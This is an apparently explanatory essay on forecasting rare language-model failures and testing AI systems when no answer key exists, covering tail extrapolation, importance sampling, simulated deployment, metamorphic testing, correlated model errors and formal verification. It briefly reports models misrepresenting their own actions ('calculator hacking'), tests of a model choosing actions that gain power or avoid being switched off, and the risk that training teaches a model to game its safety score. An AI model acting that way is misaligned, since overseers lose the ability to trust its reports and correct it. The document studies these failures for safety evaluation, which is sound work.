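For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of hazardous information. The behaviour they studied was a model producing a fixed sentence that gave the information away. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

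The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal model. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. In most of these larger misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since the average error in p itself was below 0.02.

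A fixed sentence represents most behaviours poorly, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They correctly indicated whether p for the worst query would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

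The method had a smaller advantage over the log-normal model when the behaviour was a choice between two actions, one of which might gain the model power or keep it from being switched off. For this behaviour, the researchers varied the standing instructions that give a model a job, such as health adviser. When no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a forecast is most needed, the method's average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal model.

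### What the forecasts assume

None of these deployments was more than a thousand times larger than its test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because the line on a logarithmic chart would need to be only somewhat longer. In the chatbot example, the line gives a worst-query risk of about 45% at a billion questions. But a billion questions is a million times the size of the test, and at that scale a small error in the slope would produce a much larger error in the forecast.

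Even short extrapolations are sensitive to a few scores. If the top 0.1% of questions had reached a p of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 questions would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.03%. In a test of 1,000 questions, that value of p depends largely on a single question.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of such errors to noise, because the highest score in a sample may be more or less rare than its rank suggests. With ten points, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

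A more dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of query entirely. Suppose one customer in 5,000 pastes a French invoice into an English question, and the chatbot often replies to these in French. A random test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing no such invoices, while 100,000 questions would include about 20. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary questions, however well it fits them.

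Something like this may happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had used a language model to generate each set of queries from a single instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than those of real users. The WildChat result is a good reason not to rely on Jones and colleagues' low rate of underestimates in other settings.

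If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about rare ones, a better way of extrapolating from them won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model. During extra training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, and adjusted the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of forecasts for new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model reduced it by a factor of about 3. Such training could backfire if a model learned to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks. They have not tried the method on models with more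 than 8 billion parameters.

Forecasters also have to name the behaviour in advance, because the method extrapolates only the failures that somebody has thought of. Nobody did this for the "Mordor" translation, and it may be the hardest requirement to meet for a system without a specification.

Finally, the method assumes that users do not change their queries in response to the model. People who want a forbidden answer will rephrase a request that fails, and even innocent rewording can change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make harmful replies more likely. For one request, they estimated that the probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the riskiest paraphrase.

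They also tested a forecast on these paraphrases, using the estimated probability of any harmful reply instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. The forecast of the worst case was accurate. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both. This was much easier than forecasting what new users will ask.

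### Searching for failures

Testers can also use red-teaming, in which people or programs search for queries that make a model misbehave. This can find failures that a random test would miss, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the testers choose queries that are likely to cause failures.

Importance sampling corrects for this choice. Suppose the chatbot's testers know that one question in 5,000 contains a French invoice, and they make invoices half of a 1,000-question test. Invoices are then 2,500 times as common as in real use, so each failure on one counts as 1/2,500 of a failure. If 100 of the 500 invoice questions get a French answer and no other question does, the estimated failure rate is

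100 × (1/2,500) / 1,000 = 0.00004,

or 4 in 100,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions would probably have found nothing. The correction works only if the testers know how common invoices are, and they must have thought of including them.

Kim and colleagues automated the choice of test questions. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. The models' errors were concentrated on a few values. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7, even after a majority vote over repeated runs. The researchers' program identified the values that appeared in failed questions, tested more questions with those values, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise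 estimate. It also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, a Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The method needs a test oracle that can judge the answer to every version.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its queries. They altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply by how probable it was under the original model. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

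A rare failure may also be easier to reach in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study replies that were far too long or repetitive. Their program finds the length that a tenth of replies exceed, generates more prompts whose replies pass that length, and repeats the process with those. If 30% of replies in the third round exceed the target length, the overall probability of exceeding it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method worked on 12 models with as few as 200 prompts. But the program builds its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often real users would see such replies.

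### Estimating probabilities from inside a model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a model's activations could be used to estimate how likely a failure is when a search finds none. They called the general problem low-probability estimation. The task is to take a model and a mathematically specified input distribution, and estimate the probability of an output property that is too rare to measure by random sampling. In their experiments, the property was that the model ranked a particular token first, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

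One method records the activations for a sample of inputs and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were better than random sampling.

Neither method was reliable for the rarest outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations usually gave estimates that were too high, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through the activations in stages, much as Eshra and colleagues moved through prompts. It usually did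 better than recombination when they penalised high and low estimates about equally. Recombination could do better when they penalised low estimates much more heavily, so a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

These experiments used very small language models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% when they were a hundred times too small to estimate by sampling with similar computing power. It did this only for simple networks with random weights. Even if such methods come to work on large trained models, they will need a description of the inputs, and nobody has a precise description of what real users ask.

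### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reuse real conversations instead of having to describe their users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. Another model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models.

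OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

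Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than to changes in what users asked. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for forecasts based on past queries, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one product and from fairly common failures.

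The simulation also reduces the need to name a behaviour in advance, because an automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. The test covered one fairly frequent behaviour, so it gives little evidence about rarer ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. But they note that this would not be enough if a new model had abilities, such as access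 to a new tool, that the old conversations gave it little reason to use.

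## How can a system be tested when no one can state the right answer?

Suppose a hospital wants to test a language model that reads a patient's symptoms and rates their urgency from 1 (can wait) to 5 (emergency). The hospital has the records of 100,000 past patients, so it has plenty of test inputs. Checking the model's ratings is harder, because an experienced nurse would have to read every record, and a second nurse would disagree with the first about some of the borderline cases.

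Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect output the "test oracle problem" (*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). Most of the forecasts described so far relied on an answer key or a second model that marked the answers. Testers who have neither can check something easier to verify than correctness, but each of these checks misses some errors.

### Rules that connect one answer to another

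Metamorphic testing checks whether a system's answers to related inputs fit together. A metamorphic relation is a rule on how outputs should change, or stay the same, when someone changes an input in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

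Here f is the system, R_in describes how the inputs are related, and R_out describes how the outputs should then be related. For the triage model, R_in could be "x₂ lists the same symptoms as x₁ in a different order", and R_out would be f(x₁) = f(x₂).

If a patient has chest pain, sweating and nausea, the symptoms can be listed in six orders. If the model rates the same patient 5 when chest pain comes first and 3 when it comes last, at least one of the ratings is wrong, and the hospital can find this out without asking a nurse. A program could repeat the check on all 100,000 records.

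But the model passes if it rates this patient 2 in all six orders, even though the symptoms suggest a heart attack. A model that rated every patient 2 would pass on every record. That model would fail a second relation, which requires the rating to rise when crushing chest pain is added to a mild cold. A model that rates seriously ill patients one level too low could still satisfy both relations, because the relations only compare its ratings with one another.

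Counting violations therefore gives only a minimum error rate. If 8 of 100 reordered pairs get two different ratings, at least 8 of the 200 ratings (4%) are wrong, but the true error rate could be nearly 100% because matching ratings can both be wrong. The relation also has to hold for correct ratings. If the hospital's records list symptoms in the order they appeared, reordering them changes the medical history, and a different rating may be correct.

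Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2), in about 560,000 tests. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. The rate for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

Because the test questions had human labels, the researchers could also see which errors the relations missed. In one task, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The original answer was wrong in about 29% of these tests, but the relation was violated in only about a fifth of those cases. In the rest, the model usually gave a similarly wrong answer to the altered question. Each test used a single relation, so applying several to the same question would catch more errors.

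The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, at rates that ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool. The most common cause was changing the input too much or too little. In one case, the program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, then counted a different answer as a violation.

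Randomness in a system's output can also cause violations. Cho and colleagues took about 99,000 tests that had produced violations and ran each nine more times. Only 28% produced a violation in all ten runs. If a hospital reorders a list of symptoms and the rating changes, it should therefore also run the original list twice. If those two ratings differ, the order of the symptoms may not have caused the first change.

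Even a real violation is harder to act on than an ordinary software bug. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test in conventional software leads to a particular place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters. Developers can add a safeguard or reword the instructions, then test the same relation again to see whether the failures stop.

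### Comparing independent systems

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems and flags any disagreement. If two triage models rate a patient 2 and 5, at least one is wrong. If both rate the patient 2, the tester can treat the agreement as evidence that the rating is right only by assuming that the models would rarely make the same mistake.

Long before language models, engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting program accepts the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions by comparing their outputs and treating every agreement as correct. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

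In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

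The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight of the 27 failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, one condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student tested whether the angle at the middle point of the list was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The specification was clear. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

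Programs can fail on the same input without making the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of these, independently of the other, and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail on 0.01% of them. Instead, both fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is 50 times as often.

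Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. Knight and Leveson had originally rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for one small program, and had warned against relying on that assumption where lives are at stake. They had not claimed that voting is useless.

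A recent repetition supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the programming language did not reliably prevent this.

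Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, though the worst groups failed 419 times. One program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement probably came from outvoting it.

### Errors that language models share

The evidence for ordinary questions is similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined leaderboards of models that mostly predate 2025. On one with 71 models and four answer options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both systems with better ones may therefore reduce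 errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing the systems' answers.

The overlap can be even larger in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Disagreement can still be a useful warning, even when voting is a poor way to settle it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine in ten of the majority's errors, some other model had the right answer. A lawyer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would have caught those errors, though perhaps after looking up many correct answers too.

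Adding more models also has a limit. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models had implied only about 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a tester who measures only how similar pairs of models are could underestimate how often all the models fail on the same question.

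For two models, the relationship is exact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err on 10% of cases, both err on the same case 1% of the time when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, and 4.2% of the time when ρ is 0.36. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this shared error rate to 3.3%, while halving both models' error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read models' judgements from their activations, and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only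 from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of probe, shared errors rose slightly. A tester choosing a second model should therefore probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also combined comparison with a metamorphic relation. They asked two models about pairs of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the check can detect this without anyone knowing which claim is false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true one. The check shows a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other 4 pairs, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these answers are as consistent as correct ones. The triage model that always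 outputs 2 has the same problem, but here two models agree on the wrong answer.

### Checklists of simple cases

A tester who can't state the right answer in general may still know it for simple cases. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) describes a procedure that uses such cases. The tester lists the capabilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. The other two types test metamorphic relations. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays the same, and a directional test changes something relevant and checks that the answer changes in the expected way.

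For the triage model, a minimum functionality test of negation could contain 50 records of mild colds with the words "no chest pain". If the model rates 40 of these as emergencies, it is probably reacting to "chest pain" and ignoring "no". An average over thousands of real records could hide this fault, because few of those records may contain the phrase. A set of obvious emergencies would also expose the model that rates everyone 2, which the reordering test could not do.

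In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used the checklist wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. The models from that time are out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them. Its main limit is that it only tests capabilities somebody has thought of. The share of tests passed is also not an error rate, because the tester chose the cases for their simplicity instead of drawing them from real use. A model that passes all 50 may still misread "denies any chest discomfort since Tuesday".

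### Other models as judges

When there are too many answers for people to check, developers often have another language model grade them. This grader can handle free text, which simple comparison cannot, but it has its own error rate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared a panel of nine AI judges with its best single member on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each classified by 100 people. The judges came from seven model families and disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge matched it 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. People disagreed with each other on many of the pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

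A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, here 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

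Judges that score answers against a list of criteria have similar problems. On one dataset in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the best of the comparable judges gave exactly the right score 29.8% of the time. A reference based on human raters reached only 51.4%, which shows how uncertain the "right" score was. On 92 health-related items that one specialised judge had marked wrongly, three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent.

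Shared errors also bias comparisons between models. Suppose a judge marks an answer right whenever it matches its own, and its own answers are right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 12 times. The judge reports an accuracy of 72% instead of 60%. For a model better than the judge, the judge usually reports too low an accuracy, because it rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues observed both effects.

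If people mark a random sample of the same answers, developers can correct for the judge's errors. Suppose the sample shows that the judge flags 70% of wrong answers and also 10% of right ones. If it flags 16% of all answers, the true error rate is

(0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10%.

The 70% and 10% apply only to the model and the kind of question in the sample. When the hospital changes its triage model, it needs to measure them again, especially if the new model resembles the judge.

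### Choosing what to test

All these checks still require someone to choose which inputs to try. Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests cover by counting the lines of code that at least one test runs. In 2017, a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

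The analogy with code coverage is weak, so high neuron coverage is poor evidence that a system will work. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line of code they never run, but a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons, and activating each neuron once covers few of these. If tests activate 800 of a pedestrian detector's 1,000 neurons, a picture of random noise might activate another 100. This would raise coverage from 80% to 90%, but the tester would learn nothing about how the detector handles pedestrians. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test images.

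Another approach is to search for failures directly. Simulators of driving and flight suit this well because a collision is easy to recognise, which gives testers an oracle for at least one kind of failure. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied a method called adaptive stress testing to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. In this method, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as how each aircraft moves. It scores higher for bringing the aircraft dangerously close together and for using likely disturbances to do so, so it searches for the most probable route to an accident. Researchers later used the same method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

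Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) reported in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that similar searches at DeepMind took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed. Some systems that matched human performance on average at navigating mazes failed completely in surprisingly simple ones. These systems are now dated, but the result illustrates why an average from random tests can be a poor guide to the worst case.

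People still have to interpret a simulated failure. If a pedestrian runs into the side of a stationary car, the simulator records a collision, but few people would call it the car's error. A simulated collision may also depend on something the simulator gets wrong, such as how tyres grip a wet road.

Red-teaming applies the same idea to language models, but failures are usually not as clear as a collision, so a person or a model has to judge each reply. The more thorough a search is, the more reassuring it is when it finds no failures. Kohli and colleagues noted that many image classifiers had seemed to withstand deliberately altered images until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

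### Sorting failures into kinds

A list of failures is more useful for prediction once someone finds out what the failures have in common. In 2018, Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz presented Pandora, a set of tools that combines people's observations with data from the system. They applied it to a program that captions photographs, and related the program's failures to the content of the pictures and the behaviour of its components. If captions mostly went wrong on pictures of crowded streets, for example, users could expect trouble with the next such picture before seeing its caption.

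*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) largely automates the sorting of errors. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model each wrong answer with a reference answer and, where available, correct answers from other models. The language model identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then merges similar labels into categories, revises the categories as it reads more labels, and assigns every failure to one of them.

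The researchers applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and produced ErrorAtlas, which has 17 categories of error. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by answers that left out something the question required. On three benchmarks that are hard mainly because they demand reasoning, about 44% of errors were of other kinds, such as miscalculations, so a developer who saw only the low scores might have tried to fix the wrong problem. The models the paper compares in detail, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, so the proportions may have changed.

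The categories covered 95.2% of the failures. To check the assignments, another language model compared each failure's assigned category with one other picked at random, and chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since guessing would score 50% and the random alternative will often be obviously wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that 92% of the failures are in the best of the 17 categories.

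ErrorMap also requires the wrong answers to be identified first, so it can't replace an oracle. Its categories describe mistakes, whereas a forecast has to be based on features of the input. From the category "missing required element", the hospital learns what to look for in a bad patient summary, but not which patients will get one. The hospital could write new records that differ in length and in the number of allergies, and count how often the model's summaries omit an allergy for each type of record. If omissions are common only for records longer than two pages, it can send those records to a nurse.

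### What a pass allows testers to predict

If the triage model passes 3,000 reordering tests on randomly chosen patients, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of similar patients would get a different rating if their symptoms were reordered in the same way. The tests don't measure how many ratings are wrong. Failures can support broader predictions than passes do. If the model ignores "no" in 40 of 50 simple records, the hospital can expect errors on records that mention a symptom the patient doesn't have, and can keep such records outside the model's operating envelope.

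To predict the overall error rate, someone has to judge a random sample of real cases, including cases that raised no alarm. Cheap tests can make this sample more informative. Suppose two triage models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 patients. A nurse checks the first model's ratings for 100 of these patients and finds 40 wrong. She then checks 200 of the patients on whom the models agree and finds 6 wrong, or 3%. The estimated error rate is

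0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 6.7%.

If the hospital had checked only the disagreements and assumed that the other ratings were right, it would have estimated an error rate of 4% and missed two-fifths of the errors. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate among the agreed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, so most further checking should be of those cases.

Software might eventually help the nurse find the shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' activations. It takes claims that two models both accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets. At that level it could suggest a few extra records to check, but the hospital would still need the random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

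## How much of a system can be given a formal specification?

The hospital cannot state the right urgency rating for every patient, but it can state that the order in which symptoms are listed should not change the rating. This rule is a small part of a formal specification. A tester checks it on particular patients. If the rule is precise enough, a verification tool can sometimes prove that it holds for every input in some range, including inputs that no tester would have tried.

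Engineers also use partial specifications for conventional software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, a tool the aviation industry uses to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as invalid arithmetic or reading outside an array. This specification comes from the rules of the programming language, so nobody has to write it for each program. Astrée can check programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. A program that passes will not stop because of an invalid calculation, but it may still steer the aircraft the wrong way.

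### Small changes to a known input

For neural networks, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a reference input if every input within a small distance ε (epsilon) of it receives the same label. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write this as a condition on the network's scores. If F(x)[i] is the score for label i, and the reference input x has label i, then

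F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0 for every other label j and every x′ within ε of x.

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to 0.05. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The only assumptions are that the reference photograph's label is right and that such small changes cannot turn a pedestrian into something else.

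Infinitely many inputs can lie within ε of the reference, so a tool cannot try them one by one. It can calculate with ranges instead. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 2·h1 − h2

A car brakes if y is positive. The reference input is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and ε is 0.1, so x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3]. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h1 lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The sum x1 + x2 is at most 0.9, so x1 + x2 − 1 is negative and h2 is 0. The output y therefore lies in [0.2, 1.0], which proves that the car brakes for every input in the range.

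The same method can fail to prove a true property. Suppose x1 lies in [0.6, 0.8] and x2 in [0.3, 0.5]. Then h1 lies in [0.1, 0.5] and h2 in [0, 0.3], which gives a lower bound for y of 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. But h1 is 0.1 only when x1 is 0.6, and h2 is 0.3 only when x1 is 0.8, so the two cannot happen together. The true minimum of y is 0.1, so this is a false alarm. If the tool divides the range of x1 into four equal parts and bounds y for each, the lowest bound is 0.05, which proves the property.

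The number of parts to check grows quickly as a tool divides more ranges. Halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image produces 2^784 parts. Real tools choose more carefully what to divide, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that methods for proving local robustness can handle only a limited number of neurons or of inputs that change. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs.

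### Aircraft that must avoid each other

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. In its neural-network version, a network takes in quantities such as the distance between two aircraft and their speeds, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. Because these inputs have a clear meaning, engineers can write properties that they could not write for pixels. For example, if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network should advise a strong right turn. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several such properties for networks with 300 neurons each and found counterexamples to others.

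A proof about single advisories does not show that the aircraft will stay apart, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this whole loop for the network version of an early prototype and found that collisions were still possible.

Local robustness also covers few of the possible inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, mapped the region of inputs for which the advisory is "weak left" in one kind of head-on encounter. They took three reference points in this region and drew the largest box around each that contained no input with a different advisory. The boxes covered 4.23% of the region, because its shape is irregular and a box must stop growing as soon as one side touches the edge.

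The coverage is even worse for images. Geng and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even the closest pairs were separated by much more than 0.05, the largest ε in a 2021 competition for verification tools. Proving local robustness around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images. A larger ε does not help, because the property becomes false. Within 0.2 of one training image of a 1, they found an altered image that the network classified as an 8.

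### Specifications mined from networks and data

If people cannot write a broader specification, a program might extract one from examples. Geng and colleagues ran the network on all the training images of a 1 and listed the neurons that were active for at least 99% of them and those that were inactive for at least 99%. This list, called a neural activation pattern, serves as the specification. They then used a verification tool to prove that the network classifies every input as a 1 if it matches the pattern.

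This pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%. The choice of threshold strongly affected coverage. A pattern listing only neurons that behaved the same way for all the training images covered 99% of the test images, but it also matched eight images of other digits and was too general to verify. With a threshold of 90%, the pattern covered only 11%. In the aircraft example, a pattern mined from the whole "weak left" region covered 26% of it, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%.

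The proof shows which label the network gives an input, but that label can still be wrong. Activation patterns are therefore more useful for showing which inputs the network treats alike than for showing that it labels them correctly. In the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, for example, the pattern for "wolf" might include neurons that respond to snow. A tool could then prove that every matching picture gets the label "wolf", including a picture of a dog in snow.

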